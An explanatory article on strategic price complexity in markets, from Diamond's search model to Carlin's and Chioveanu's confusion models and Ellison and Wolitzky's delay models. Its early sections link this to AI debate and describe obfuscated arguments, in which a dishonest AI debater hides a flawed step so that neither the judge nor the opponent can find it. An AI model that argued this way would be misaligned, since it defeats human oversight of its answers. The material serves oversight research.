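# Strategic price complexity in markets and the cost of finding a flawed step in AI debate

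## A buyer comparing prices and a judge checking an argument

Obfuscation means deliberately making a price or an argument harder to learn, understand or check. Economists study how sellers do this to buyers, for example when a bank spreads its charges over a long list of fees or a web shop holds back the delivery charge until the last screen. AI safety researchers have found a similar problem in AI debate, a method of supervision in which AI systems argue for competing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. A dishonest debater can sometimes write an argument so long, and so nearly right, that nobody can find the mistake.

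A borrower with mortgage offers from two lenders can compare them using *Compare and negotiate your loan offers*, a guide from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). It names eight figures to look at on each offer, from the interest rate to the cash due at closing, and warns against relying on some others. For example, a low property tax estimate does not make a loan cheap, because the lender does not control property taxes. To compare the offers, the CFPB suggests taking everything the borrower will pay over the first five years and subtracting the part that pays down the loan. Suppose these figures are $98,000 and $21,000 for one lender, and $101,000 and $20,000 for a rival that advertises "no closing costs". The first loan costs $77,000 over five years and the second costs $81,000, so a borrower who went by the advertisement would pick the more expensive loan.

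*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a hypothetical judge who has to rule on a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. One false lemma is enough to invalidate the proof, and the judge has no hope of finding it alone. But if a critic says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, the judge can ignore almost everything else and listen to the two sides argue about that lemma until the dispute comes down to an inference simple enough for a layperson to check.

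### Search costs and the Diamond result

The borrower faces a search cost, which is the time or effort a buyer spends to learn one seller's price. Part of that cost is outside any seller's control, such as the drive to the branch. In *A search cost model of obfuscation*, Ellison and Wolitzky (2012) separated that part from the time a seller adds on purpose, for instance by making a fee schedule so complicated that customers struggle to work out their monthly payments.

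*Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets* (Beckett, 2024) describes a market without search costs, which provides a baseline for seeing how those costs affect prices. Two sellers offer identical objects that each cost 100 tokens to make, and buyers see both prices and take the lower. If both sellers charge 500, either can charge 499 and win every sale. The undercutting continues until the price is at cost or a token or two above it. It stops there because a seller would gain nothing by charging less and sell nothing by charging more. Economists call this an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no participant can gain by changing only their own.

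In *A Model of Price Adjustment*, the economist Peter Diamond (1971) showed that even a small cost of visiting another shop can undermine price competition. In his model, there are many identical shops, and a shopper learns a price only by walking in. Each shopper has a cutoff price and leaves if the shop asks more. Because of the cost of going elsewhere, the cutoff is a little above the price the shopper expects next door. Shops raise their prices to match, later shoppers come to expect the higher price, and the cutoffs rise again. After a finite time, the price reaches the level a monopolist would charge, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, without any agreement among them.

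In his MIT lecture slides *Consumer Search* (2022), Glenn Ellison proved a simpler version of the result, in which sellers set their prices once and buyers know what prices to expect. Invented numbers can illustrate the proof. A unit costs the seller $10 to make, and each buyer wants 30 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars. The seller's profit on each visitor is therefore (*p* − 10)(30 − *p*), which peaks at *p* = 20, the monopoly price. Each price quote costs the buyer 50 cents.

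Suppose all sellers charge the competitive price of $10. A buyer takes 20 units and the seller makes no profit. Now one seller raises its price to $10.02. A buyer already in that shop would pay about 40 cents more in total, which is less than the 50 cents another quote would cost, so the buyer stays. The seller now earns about 40 cents instead of nothing, so $10 was not an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies at every higher price below $20. It fails at $20 because a further increase would lower the profit per visitor. Sellers have no reason to cut the price from $20 either. At $19 the profit per visitor drops from $100 to $99, and the cut attracts no new buyers because they learn of it only once they are in the shop.

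With a search cost of 5 cents, each price increase would be smaller, but prices would still rise to the monopoly level. The proof requires only that the search cost be above zero and below the benefit a buyer gets from buying at the monopoly price ($50 in this example). If the cost were higher than that benefit, nobody would shop. Adding sellers doesn't lower prices either, because in Diamond's model a new shop takes its share of the customers and charges the same price as the others.

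Real prices do not behave like this, and Diamond did not claim that they did. He admitted choosing many of his assumptions for mathematical convenience. He expected the price to settle between the competitive and monopoly levels if a reputation for low prices drew customers to a shop. His equilibrium also has only one price, whereas real shops charge different prices for the same thing. In *Lecture 9*, Sara Ellison (2014) told her students that when she shopped for a smartphone, the same handset with the same monthly charge cost $75, $100 or $200 depending on where she looked.

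Prices spread out once the model includes some buyers who search for free, perhaps because they enjoy hunting for bargains. If all sellers charge the same price above cost, one of them can cut its price by a cent and win every bargain hunter. If all charge their cost, one can raise its price slightly and still sell to the people who happened to walk in. If the prices differ, the cheapest seller can raise its price a little without losing anyone. So no fixed list of prices is stable. A mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, can be stable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player might choose each throw with probability one third. For a shop, a mixed strategy might mean full price in most weeks and a discount in weeks that its rivals cannot predict. Varian (1980), in *A Model of Sales*, interpreted such randomised prices as ordinary shop sales.

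### Why a single seller would bother

With bargain hunters in the market, prices rise gradually as the other buyers' search costs rise, instead of jumping straight to the monopoly level. Profits rise too, so sellers as a group would like searching to be slow and tedious.

Every seller may want search costs to be higher across the market, yet none may gain by raising them alone. Ellison and Ellison called this a collective action problem in *Search and Obfuscation in a Technologically Changing Retail Environment*. Sellers could agree to raise search costs together, but then, as Ellison and Wolitzky asked, "why collude on obfuscation rather than just colluding directly on price?" In the mattress market, the manufacturer solves the problem for retailers by giving nearly identical mattresses a different model name for each retailer, so no customer can compare them across shops.

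An older argument made obfuscation look even less likely. If buyers assume that only a seller with something to hide would be obscure, they will avoid obscure sellers, and obfuscation will be unprofitable. Beckett cites work from the late 1970s and early 1980s that makes this argument, along with later work on what happens when buyers do not make that inference.

Economists had to show that a seller acting alone gains by making its own price harder to learn. Carlin did this in 2009 with a model in which confused buyers pick a seller at random. Ellison and Wolitzky did it with a model in which buyers visit sellers one at a time and are less willing to visit another after a long first visit.

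### Debate before a judge

Developers train AI systems partly by having people rate what the systems produce, which works only as long as people can tell good work from bad. Irving and his co-authors, then at the research company OpenAI, proposed AI debate to help the human rater. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The rater, acting as judge, reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards each system for winning. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains the other loses, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

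"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents thought decisive, not a full list of the merits of each place. A debater who abandons its answer halfway, for example if Alice switches to Hawaii, loses.

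All of this depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They wrote that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter, and they did not claim to have proved it for human judges.

Irving and colleagues did have a mathematical argument for optimism. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, a count the judge could never make by hand. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false too, and Bob picks a false one. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after about thirty rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues showed that, in general, perfect play before a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains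 the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks a solution from a single AI system reaches the class NP, which computer scientists believe to be much smaller.

In every round, Bob has to know which half is false. The theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, so he can count the primes himself, but a real AI system has limits. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that human debaters playing the dishonest side could often exploit such limits with what they called obfuscated arguments, in which almost every step is right and neither debater can say which step is wrong.

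### Four costs

Dealing with an argument can take several kinds of work, and it matters who has to do each kind. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that helps to distinguish them. An AI system has done a social science research project and claims that one of the project's statistical assumptions is sound. The judge will accept this if a majority of the 99 published papers in the area are correct and support the assumption. The system claims that 50 of them meet both conditions.

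*Reading cost* is the judge's effort to follow a debater's statements. Here the judge has to understand the assumption and see why a list of 50 papers would justify it. A judge can fail to follow a debate even when every step is simple. Irving and colleagues worried about a debate of 100 statements before a judge who can take in only three at a time.

*Checking cost* is the effort the judge needs to test one given step of an argument. In the example, the judge opens one named paper and decides whether it is correct and supports the assumption.

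*Locating cost* is the work needed to find which step of a flawed argument is wrong, whoever does it. Suppose that one of the 50 papers is bad and the other 49 are fine. The claim of a majority then fails, but somebody may have to go through all 50 to be sure of finding the bad one. Finding a bad paper can be much easier in a longer list, though. If the system had claimed 66 supporting papers, at least 17 of them would have to be bad before the majority disappeared, so a critic who opened one at random would find a bad one about a quarter of the time.

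*Verification cost* is the judge's total effort to decide whether an argument holds, including reading, checking and any search for flaws left to the judge. The judge checks one paper if the opposing debater names the bad one, but may have to check all 50 if the opponent can say only that something on the list is wrong.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the favourable case as a procedure. One AI system writes out every step of its work, the other points to a single step, and the judge checks only that step, however long the work is. The post's example is a law drafted by an AI system. The New York official Robert Moses gained enormous power from a few phrases he had placed in bills, which the legislators passed without noticing what those phrases did. Paying expert lawyers to closely examine every draft would cost a fortune, but an opponent as skilled as Moses could point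 to the phrase.

### Two questions and the evidence on them

A debater who makes an argument harder for a judge to check and a seller who makes prices harder for a buyer to compare both create more work for the less informed party. But a patient buyer can always find out the price eventually, and the seller knew it all along, while even the debater who wrote an obfuscated argument may not know which step is flawed.

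It is also unclear whether adding debaters would make matters worse. Irving and colleagues treated two debaters as the simplest version of the game and sketched others with more. People usually expect more competition to help, but complexity rises with the number of sellers in Carlin's model and falls once there are enough sellers in Ellison and Wolitzky's.

Some of the evidence comes from formal models, which show what follows from their assumptions but can be badly wrong about the world, as Diamond's prediction of a single price was. Market experiments test such predictions on people. Outside the laboratory, products with more fees usually have more features too, so Beckett had participants trade identical objects and varied only how many parts a seller could split the price into. Field studies have less control but observe real shops. Ellison and Ellison studied online sellers of computer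 memory who advertised a basic module at about $50, then steered visitors towards one that was priced $15 higher but cost the seller only a dollar or two more.

Debate experiments compare how often judges are right with and without a debate, and the result depends on the judge. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the AI model GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, though a drop of that size could be due to chance.

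No one seems to have published a study comparing the two fields, so any claim that applies a result from one to the other is an inference rather than a finding.

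## Models in which confused buyers choose at random

A seller acting alone can profit from obfuscation if one complicated price makes the whole market harder to understand. Carlin (2009), in *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets*, built a model on this idea to explain why prices for effectively the same financial product vary widely, and why they stay above cost even with many sellers, sometimes rising as more enter. In the model, sellers complicate their prices, which keeps some buyers from finding out who is cheapest.

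### The model

Several sellers offer an identical product. Each chooses a price and a level of complexity without seeing the others' choices, and complexity costs the seller nothing. The sellers' complexity levels together determine the confused share, which is the fraction of buyers who cannot compare the offers. Informed buyers all go to the cheapest seller. Confused buyers pick a seller at random, so each seller gets an equal share of them whatever it charges. Nobody pays more than the product is worth to them, because even a confused buyer sees the total at the checkout and can walk away.

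Carlin lets sellers choose any level of complexity between a minimum and a maximum, but in equilibrium they use only the two extremes. *A More General Model of Price Complexity* (Chioveanu, 2019) gives sellers just two options, a simple price or a complex one, and works out the resulting prices and profits in full.

Picking at random can represent several kinds of behaviour. In an earlier draft with the same title, Chioveanu (2018) assumed that buyers differ in how much time they have. Each buyer learns from friends or the news how complicated the market is, and compares prices only if they have time to go through them all. Buyers without enough time pick at random or stay with their current supplier.

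In Carlin's model, buyers know how complicated the market is but not which sellers made it so. A seller who adds complexity therefore loses no customers for being obscure, and there are more confused buyers for the sellers to share. This avoids the collective action problem. As Ellison and Wolitzky pointed out, one seller's added complexity has the same effect as a smaller increase that all the sellers had agreed on.

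### Why sellers mix simple and complex prices

An example with invented numbers shows how the equilibrium works. Two sellers face 1,000 buyers, each of whom wants one unit and would pay up to $100 for it. The product costs nothing to make. If both prices are simple, nobody is confused. One complex price confuses 200 buyers, and two confuse 400.

If both sellers were certain to keep their prices simple, they would undercut each other until they earned nothing. Either could then do better by making its price complex and charging $100. This would confuse 200 buyers, half of whom would pick the expensive seller by chance and pay it $10,000 in total.

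Now suppose both sellers were certain to use complex prices. Each would have 200 confused customers at any price, and could earn $20,000 by charging them $100. The 600 informed buyers would still go to whoever was cheaper, so the sellers would randomise their prices, as in Varian's model of sales. Neither would charge less than $25, since selling to 800 buyers at that price brings in the same $20,000. But a seller charging $25 would be better off with a simple price. Only 200 buyers would then be confused, so the seller would earn $22,500 by selling to all 800 informed buyers and 100 of the confused ones.

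A similar switch rules out any equilibrium in which some sellers always set complex prices and the others always set simple ones, so sellers have to randomise their complexity as well as their prices. Carlin and Chioveanu both looked for an equilibrium in which all sellers follow the same mixed strategy. In that equilibrium, a seller presents its price simply if it is below a certain cutoff and in a complex way if it is above.

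In the example, the cutoff is $33.33, and each seller's price is equally likely to fall above or below it. Simple prices start at $15.79 and average about $22. Complex prices go up to $100 and average about $55. A seller expects to earn $15,000 from any price in the range, so it has no reason to favour one over another.

The cutoff exists because confusing the 200 buyers helps the more expensive seller and hurts the cheaper one. The more expensive seller sells nothing to these buyers while they are informed, so confusing them brings it 100 new customers. The cheaper seller already has all 200, and confusing them would send 100 to its rival. A seller therefore wants confusion when it is more likely to be the expensive one.

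### Why more sellers means more complexity

With *n* sellers, a seller that is not the cheapest gains 1/*n* of the buyers it confuses, while the cheapest seller keeps only 1/*n* of the buyers it confuses. For example, if one of ten sellers confuses 100 buyers, it gains 10 customers if it is not the cheapest and loses 90 if it is. The expected gain and loss are equal when the seller's chance of being the cheapest is 1/*n*, and the seller benefits from complexity when its chance is lower.

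This calculation relies on Carlin's assumption that each complex price confuses the same number of buyers, however many other prices are complex. The function that turns the sellers' complexity choices into the share of buyers who are confused is called the confusion technology, and Carlin's is linear.

The balance point also gives the probability that a seller chooses complexity, which can be written as *h*. A seller charging the cutoff price is the cheapest only if all *n* − 1 rivals have drawn higher prices, which means that all of them are complex. The chance of this is *h* multiplied by itself *n* − 1 times. Setting it equal to 1/*n* gives

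h = n^(−1/(n − 1))

This is 0.50 for two sellers, 0.58 for three, 0.63 for four and 0.77 for ten. It approaches 1 as the number of sellers grows.

Complexity rises because the chance of being cheapest falls much faster than 1/*n*. Suppose any given rival is equally likely to price above or below a seller. Against one rival, the seller has a 1 in 2 chance of being cheapest, which makes it indifferent between simple and complex pricing. Against nine rivals, its chance is 1 in 512, far below the 1 in 10 it would need. It is then very unlikely to win the informed buyers, so it does better by confusing more buyers.

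Other models with different kinds of confusion give similar results. In *Competition over agents with boundedly rational expectations* (Spiegler, 2006), buyers judge a complicated offer by sampling part of it, and sellers respond to more competition by obfuscating more instead of cutting prices. In *Price Competition with Consumer Confusion* (Chioveanu and Zhou, 2013), differences in format, such as a price per item next to a price per kilogram, can also confuse buyers. Sellers in this model rely more on complex formats as their number grows, which can raise total profits and hurt buyers. The result depends on how buyers search, so Ellison and Wolitzky's model can give the opposite result.

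### When complex prices add up differently

A linear confusion technology is a convenient assumption that may not hold. Buyers who have struggled through several price lists full of jargon may find the next one easier, in which case each complex price confuses fewer additional buyers than the one before, and the technology is concave. It is convex if each complex price confuses more additional buyers than the one before, as may happen when buyers cope with one or two difficult price lists but give up at the third.

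Chioveanu captured this with a single number, β. Each additional complex price confuses β times as many new buyers as the previous one did. The number of confused buyers is therefore a concave function of the number of complex prices when β is below 1, linear as in Carlin's model when β is 1, and convex when β is above 1. Suppose there are three sellers, and 700 buyers are confused if all three set complex prices. With β = 2, the first complex price confuses 100 buyers, the second adds 200 and the third adds 400. With β = 1/2, the first confuses 400, the second adds 200 and the third adds 100.

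If *M* is the confused share when all *n* sellers are complex, the confused share when *j* of them are complex is

M × (β^j − 1) / (β^n − 1)

for any β other than 1, and M × j/n in the linear case.

The probability of choosing complexity now depends on β as well as on the number of sellers. Writing *x* for the linear answer, n^(−1/(n − 1)), Chioveanu's general formula is

h = x / (1 + (β − 1)(1 − x))

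With β = 1 the denominator is 1 and the formula reduces to the linear one. A higher β makes sellers choose complexity less often. At the cutoff price, a seller wins the informed buyers only if all its rivals choose complex prices. If β is above 1, this is when one more complex price would confuse the most people, so a seller that might have the lowest price has a lot to lose from complexity. A high-priced seller would like to create some confusion when its rivals choose simple prices, but its complex price then has little effect.

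The table gives the probability that a seller chooses complexity, followed by the average confused share as a fraction of its maximum.

| Sellers | Complex, β = 1/2 | Complex, β = 1 | Complex, β = 2 | Confused, β = 1/2 | Confused, β = 1 | Confused, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
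| 10 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

(Chioveanu's own table assumes that at most 40% of buyers can be confused, yet it lists confused shares as high as 0.998. Those figures agree with the paper's formula only if they are fractions of the maximum, so 0.998 means just under 40% of all buyers.)

Sellers choose complexity more often as their number grows, whatever the value of β, but the share of buyers who are confused does not always rise. With β = 1/2, nearly all buyers who can be confused are confused once there are ten sellers. With β = 2, the confused share halves as the number of sellers grows from two to ten, even though each seller becomes almost twice as likely to choose complexity.

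This is possible because a few simple prices greatly reduce confusion when β is 2. With ten sellers, each switch from complex to simple roughly halves the number of confused buyers, and on average between three and four of the ten are simple. As the market grows very large, any given seller becomes almost certain to be complex, but the expected number of simple sellers still rises slowly, and the confused share goes to zero. Chioveanu proved that the confused share goes to zero for every β above 1. For β of 1 or below, it goes to its maximum.

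But "very large" can mean larger than most real markets. With β = 1.2 in Chioveanu's formula, the average confused share is 43% of its maximum with two sellers and 57% with ten. It then starts to fall, but with fifty sellers it is still 47%, higher than with two. A regulator who knew only that the technology was convex would not know whether one more seller would help.

The value of β therefore matters, and Chioveanu suggested estimating the confusion technology from data on how complex a market is and how many of its customers choose badly. Researchers have measured the complexity of financial products by, for example, the length of their descriptions or the number of technical terms.

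### Who pays

Every buyer in the model buys one unit and production is free, so the average price paid is the sellers' total profit divided by the number of buyers. In the linear example with 1,000 buyers, of whom at most 400 can be confused, the average price is $30.00 with two sellers. It falls to $28.73 with three, then rises to $28.90 with four and $31.87 with ten. It approaches $40 as the number of sellers grows.

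Other values of β give very different results. As the number of sellers grows from two to ten, the average price falls from $22.22 to about $6 with β = 2, but rises from $35.56 to nearly $40 with β = 1/2.

The changes in the linear case are small overall but large for each group of buyers. When the number of sellers rises from two to ten, the average price that informed buyers pay falls from about $26 to about $13, because they have more offers to choose from and the lowest price that any seller might charge falls from about $16 to about $4. The average price that confused buyers pay rises from about $47 to about $74, because complex prices now average $90. The number of confused buyers also rises, from 200 to about 310. Someone who looked only at the best price available would therefore conclude that competition was working well.

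Confusion also raises the price informed buyers pay. If no buyers were confused, two sellers would compete the price down to zero. In the two-seller example, informed buyers pay about $26, because sellers can always charge confused customers $100 instead and so will not cut their prices far to win the informed ones.

### Better-informed buyers

A government might respond by teaching people to understand prices. Chioveanu modeled this as a lower maximum share of confused buyers, with β unchanged. If training halves the maximum in the linear example from 400 buyers to 200, it also halves the number confused by a single complex price, from 200 to 100. The average price with two sellers then falls from $30 to $15.

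Each seller still chooses complexity exactly half the time, because the training halves both what an expensive seller gains from complexity and what a cheap seller loses from it. Anyone who judged the programme by whether price lists had become simpler would wrongly conclude that it had failed. Prices would also be more spread out, because the lowest price falls while some sellers still charge close to $100.

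### What the model leaves out

Complexity is free in the model, but a real company has to pay someone to design a complicated tariff and answer questions about it. The model also leaves out the time that informed buyers spend comparing complicated offers. Chioveanu acknowledged that complexity might hurt buyers directly in this way, even if it did not affect the price.

Another simplification is that the maximum confused share does not change as sellers enter. In the linear example, each of two sellers can confuse 20% of buyers, but each of ten can confuse only 4%. If a longer list of options overwhelms people, the maximum should rise with the number of sellers, and Chioveanu's conclusions about very large markets would still hold. If the maximum falls, as it does in one of Carlin's two examples, the confused share can go to zero even when the technology is linear or concave.

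The assumption that confused buyers learn nothing from complexity is harder to accept. In the equilibrium, every complex price is higher than every simple one. A confused buyer who noticed this could ignore the numbers, pick any simple offer and avoid the worst prices. Chioveanu and Zhou made the same assumption in their model and gave two reasons for it. People who cannot compare two prices are unlikely to work out the sellers' equilibrium strategy, and people who buy a mortgage once or twice in their lives get little chance to learn from experience. The pattern may also be harder to spot in practice. *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets*, a laboratory test of Carlin's model, found weaker evidence with human buyers than with simulated ones that expensive sellers chose complexity more often.

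Real buyers seem to avoid complexity to some extent. Edwards (2018), in *Pricing and obfuscation with complexity averse consumers*, cited a retail experiment in which people associated complex promotions with higher prices and were less likely to buy products that had them. Edwards changed the model so that some confused buyers choose whichever of two sellers has the simpler price, while the others still choose at random.

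If some confused buyers prefer the simpler offer, sellers have a reason to compete on simplicity. In the two-seller example, if half of the confused buyers do, each seller chooses complexity a quarter of the time instead of half the time, and the average price falls from $30 to $17.50.

It does not eliminate complexity unless all the confused buyers prefer simple offers. If both sellers kept their prices simple, nobody would be confused and profits would be zero, so one of them would gain by complicating its price. Edwards found that complexity can disappear more easily if some buyers are confused even by simple prices. Suppose that 100 buyers are confused when both prices are simple, 200 when one is complex and 300 when both are, and that half of the confused buyers again prefer simplicity. Both sellers then keep their prices simple, because they can earn something from the 100 buyers who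 are always confused, and a seller that complicated its price would lose too many customers to its rival.

Educating buyers can raise prices in this market. Suppose a programme teaches those 100 buyers to understand simple prices but doesn't help them with complex ones. Two sellers with simple prices would then have no confused customers to profit from, so each seller would go back to choosing complexity a third of the time. By Edwards's formulas, the average price would rise from $10 to $16.67. In Chioveanu's version, where education reduces confusion by the same proportion at every level of complexity, it always lowers prices.

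Preferring the simpler offer can also be a mistake. Some kinds of complexity, such as a website's layout, take longer to change than a price. Edwards also analysed a version in which sellers commit to a level of complexity before setting their prices. A seller known to be simpler can count on the confused buyers who like simplicity, so it has less need to cut its price. When the two sellers differ in complexity, buyers who choose the simpler one pay the higher price on average.

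## Models in which buyers visit sellers one at a time

In Carlin's model, confused buyers pick a seller at random and don't search further. Many real shoppers get one quote and then decide whether to get another, so the first seller has a chance to discourage them from searching on. Ellison and Wolitzky modelled this decision in two ways, and in both models a seller acting alone can gain by wasting its visitors' time.

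### The model

Several sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to make. Each chooses a price and an amount of delay. A fraction μ of the buyers already know every price. The others visit sellers in random order. A visit takes an unavoidable time τ plus any delay the seller adds, for instance by having a salesperson talk at length before giving the price. Buyers know how much delay sellers typically add, but they learn a particular seller's delay only by experiencing it. Returning to an earlier seller takes no time.

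Spending a total time *t* on shopping costs an uninformed buyer *g*(*t*), measured in money. Suppose a buyer has already spent time *t*₀ and the best price so far is *p*₀. If the next seller adds a delay of *t*, another visit costs

g(t₀ + τ + t) − g(t₀)

and the buyer averages this over the delays the next seller might choose. The benefit is the expected saving. For a buyer who wants one unit, the saving is the gap between *p*₀ and the next price if the next price is lower, and nothing if it is higher. The buyer should go on if the expected saving exceeds the expected cost, and otherwise stop. Looking one visit ahead is enough, because later visits cost at least as much and have a better price to beat.

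If sellers can add delay at no cost to themselves, then in equilibrium every uninformed buyer buys from the first seller they visit. The most expensive seller has no informed customers, so it would sell nothing if its visitors looked elsewhere. It therefore adds enough delay to keep them, and cheaper sellers can do the same.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a second quote is worth. Two sellers face 1,000 buyers, each of whom wants one unit and would pay up to $1 for it. Of these buyers, 300 are informed. A seller charging $1 sells only to its half of the 700 uninformed buyers and earns $350. It could earn the same by charging 54 cents and selling to all 300 informed buyers as well. Between these two prices the sellers randomise, as in Varian's model of sales, so that every price earns $350. If *F*(*p*) is the probability that a seller charges *p* or less, this means

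p × [350 + 300 × (1 − F(p))] = 350

The average price is 72 cents, so a buyer who finds a price of $1 expects to save about 28 cents by visiting the other seller. The buyer will stay with the first seller only if the second visit costs at least that much.

### Raising the price and the delay together

In their first model, Ellison and Wolitzky assumed that *g* is convex, meaning that each extra minute of searching burdens the buyer a little more than the one before, whereas economists usually assume that every minute is equally burdensome. Someone with a free afternoon may not mind the first half hour of shopping, but each further half hour takes time away from something better.

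Suppose that *t* minutes of shopping cost a buyer *t* + *t*²/100 cents, and that a visit without delay takes five minutes. The first visit then costs 5.25 cents and the second costs 5.75 cents. If sellers could not add delay, neither could charge $1, because a buyer quoted that price would make a second visit, which costs 5.75 cents and has an expected saving of 28 cents. For a buyer quoted the top price, the expected saving from a second quote is 27.8% of that price, whatever the price is. The top price would therefore be about 20.7 cents, where the expected saving equals the cost of the second visit, and the average price would be about 15 cents.

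If sellers can add delay, a seller charging the top price of 20.7 cents can keep its visitors for six minutes instead of five. This raises the cost of their next visit from 5.75 to 5.85 cents, so the seller can charge 0.1 cents more without losing them. It also loses no informed buyers, because none of them buy at the top price.

Ellison and Wolitzky called this a "double deviation". A higher price alone would have sent visitors to the other seller, and a longer delay alone would have earned nothing. The same move is profitable at any top price below $1, so the only possible equilibrium price distribution goes up to $1, the monopoly price, and has an average of 72 cents.

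Even slight convexity in *g* is enough to make sellers want to delay buyers. If *t* minutes of shopping cost *t* + *t*²/10,000 cents, an extra minute at one seller would add only a thousandth of a cent to the cost of the next visit. The seller would still gain, because delaying buyers costs it nothing, and the equilibrium prices would be the same. If *g* were a straight line, time already spent would not affect the cost of the next visit, and an equilibrium could have a top price below $1. If buyers got faster with practice, so that *g* curved the other way, a seller would discourage the next visit by keeping the current one short.

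One seller's extra minute does little to keep a buyer from leaving. The delay the buyer expects at the next shop matters more. With the original cost of *t* + *t*²/100 cents, and every seller adding the same delay, each visit must last at least 18 minutes for the second to cost 27.8 cents. Visits cannot last longer than about 22.6 minutes, because the first would then cost more than an uninformed buyer expects to gain from shopping. The model does not determine how long visits last within this range, or whether some sellers add more delay than others.

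Delay makes uninformed buyers lose both money and time. Without it, they would pay about 15 cents on average, spend five minutes shopping, and end up about 80 cents better off than if they bought nothing. With delay, they are at most 6.5 cents better off. Informed buyers lose no time, but the average price they pay rises from about 13 cents to 65 cents. Even a seller that adds no delay benefits, because its rivals' delays discourage its customers from leaving.

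Because the model assumes that delay costs sellers nothing, a seller never loses by adding more of it. If buyers' search costs varied widely enough, every seller would want endless delay to keep the visitors most likely to leave, and uninformed buyers would stop shopping. Ellison and Wolitzky thought this unlikely in practice because real customers walk out when a visit takes much longer than they expected.

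### Cheaper search, longer delays

Suppose a better website cuts the unavoidable part of a visit from five minutes to two. If sellers can add delay, prices do not change. Visits must still last at least 18 minutes to deter a second search, so sellers add at least 16 minutes instead of 13. If sellers could not add delay, the top price in the example would fall from 20.7 cents to 7.6 cents.

Ellison and Wolitzky proved that, in their first model, the unavoidable search cost has no effect on prices or profits as long as uninformed buyers are willing to shop at all. When that cost falls, the range of delays that sellers can add in equilibrium moves up.

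They also proved that reducing the unavoidable time per visit benefits uninformed buyers, though only in a weak sense. Every earlier outcome remains possible, since sellers can add back exactly the time saved, but better outcomes may become possible too. In the example, if the unavoidable time falls from 21 minutes to 15, visits can shrink to 18 minutes. A cut from five minutes to two makes no difference if all sellers add the same delay.

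Ellison and Ellison gave several reasons to expect more obfuscation as technology makes search easier. Easy price comparison makes competition fiercer, so sellers have more to gain by escaping it. Sellers can use websites to persuade customers to buy upgrades, which once required trained sales staff. Easier payment also lets sellers charge separately for more parts of a product, as airlines do for legroom and early boarding.

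Complete offsetting is probably too extreme. Ellison and Wolitzky acknowledged that search still worked fairly well for at least some customers of the online computer-parts sellers in Ellison and Ellison's study. They suggested that effective obfuscation takes a lot of cleverness, which could make it expensive. The result also depends on the sellers offering identical products. In *Greater search cost reduces prices* (2020), two sellers offer products that suit different buyers, and prices fall as search costs rise.

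A simulation in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) found that sellers' responses can also undo the benefit of a better tool for comparing prices. A language model chose between subscription contracts from two sellers, who could vary their markup and how they described their fees. The model picked the best offer 84% of the time with a calculator and 69% of the time when it was given verified total prices instead. The calculator was also better for the buyer when every combination of prices and descriptions was equally likely.

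Ning then computed which combinations the sellers would have an incentive to choose. The buyer's worst outcome among these was 53 units of surplus with verified totals and 33 with the calculator, which reversed the earlier ranking. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because repeating the calculation on resampled scenarios gave differences ranging from 13 units in the calculator's favour to 34 against it. Ning also calculated the sellers' responses instead of observing real sellers adapt.

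### When a slow visit suggests that all visits are slow

A homeowner who has never renovated a kitchen does not know how long it takes to get a quote. If the first contractor spends an evening discussing the job and two weeks preparing a bid, the homeowner may assume that every contractor will take as long.

In their second model, Ellison and Wolitzky assumed that every minute of search is equally burdensome, but that nobody knows in advance the minimum length of a visit, which is the same for all sellers. A buyer sees how long the first visit lasted, but not how much of that time the seller added. A seller can therefore add delay to make the buyer expect slow visits elsewhere, a tactic economists call signal-jamming.

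In equilibrium, buyers know how much delay to expect from a seller at a given price, so they subtract it and correctly work out the unavoidable time. Sellers still have to add the delay. If one left it out, buyers would subtract it anyway and expect visits to other sellers to be quicker than they are.

This leads sellers to add more delay than they usually need. Suppose buyers value their time at one cent a minute, and a visit without added delay takes ten minutes on average but could take as little as four. There are again two sellers and 30% of buyers are informed, but the top price is now 50 cents. A buyer who finds that price expects to save about 14 cents by getting a second quote, so visits averaging 14 minutes would usually be enough to stop the search. But if a visit without added delay turned out to take only four minutes, visitors would realise this and leave. Sellers therefore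 add about ten minutes to keep visitors even in that case, and the average visit lasts about 20 minutes.

Ellison and Wolitzky called this problem excess obfuscation. It gets worse as the shortest possible visit gets shorter. If a visit could take as little as one minute, with the average still ten, sellers would add about 13 minutes at the same prices. Buyers who expect to waste that much time will not shop if prices are also high, so the highest top price the market can sustain falls from 94 cents to 91. Excess obfuscation therefore lowers prices, but it can still hurt buyers as well as sellers.

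The top price in this model can be below the monopoly level. In the example with a shortest visit of four minutes, it could be anywhere from about 14 to 94 cents. A seller that charges more than buyers thought possible cannot control how they interpret its delay. If they decide that it was stalling and that other sellers are quick, they will leave.

In a 2009 working paper, Ellison and Wolitzky showed that sellers in this model also tend to add more delay, on average, when the unavoidable search time falls, although prices can now change as well.

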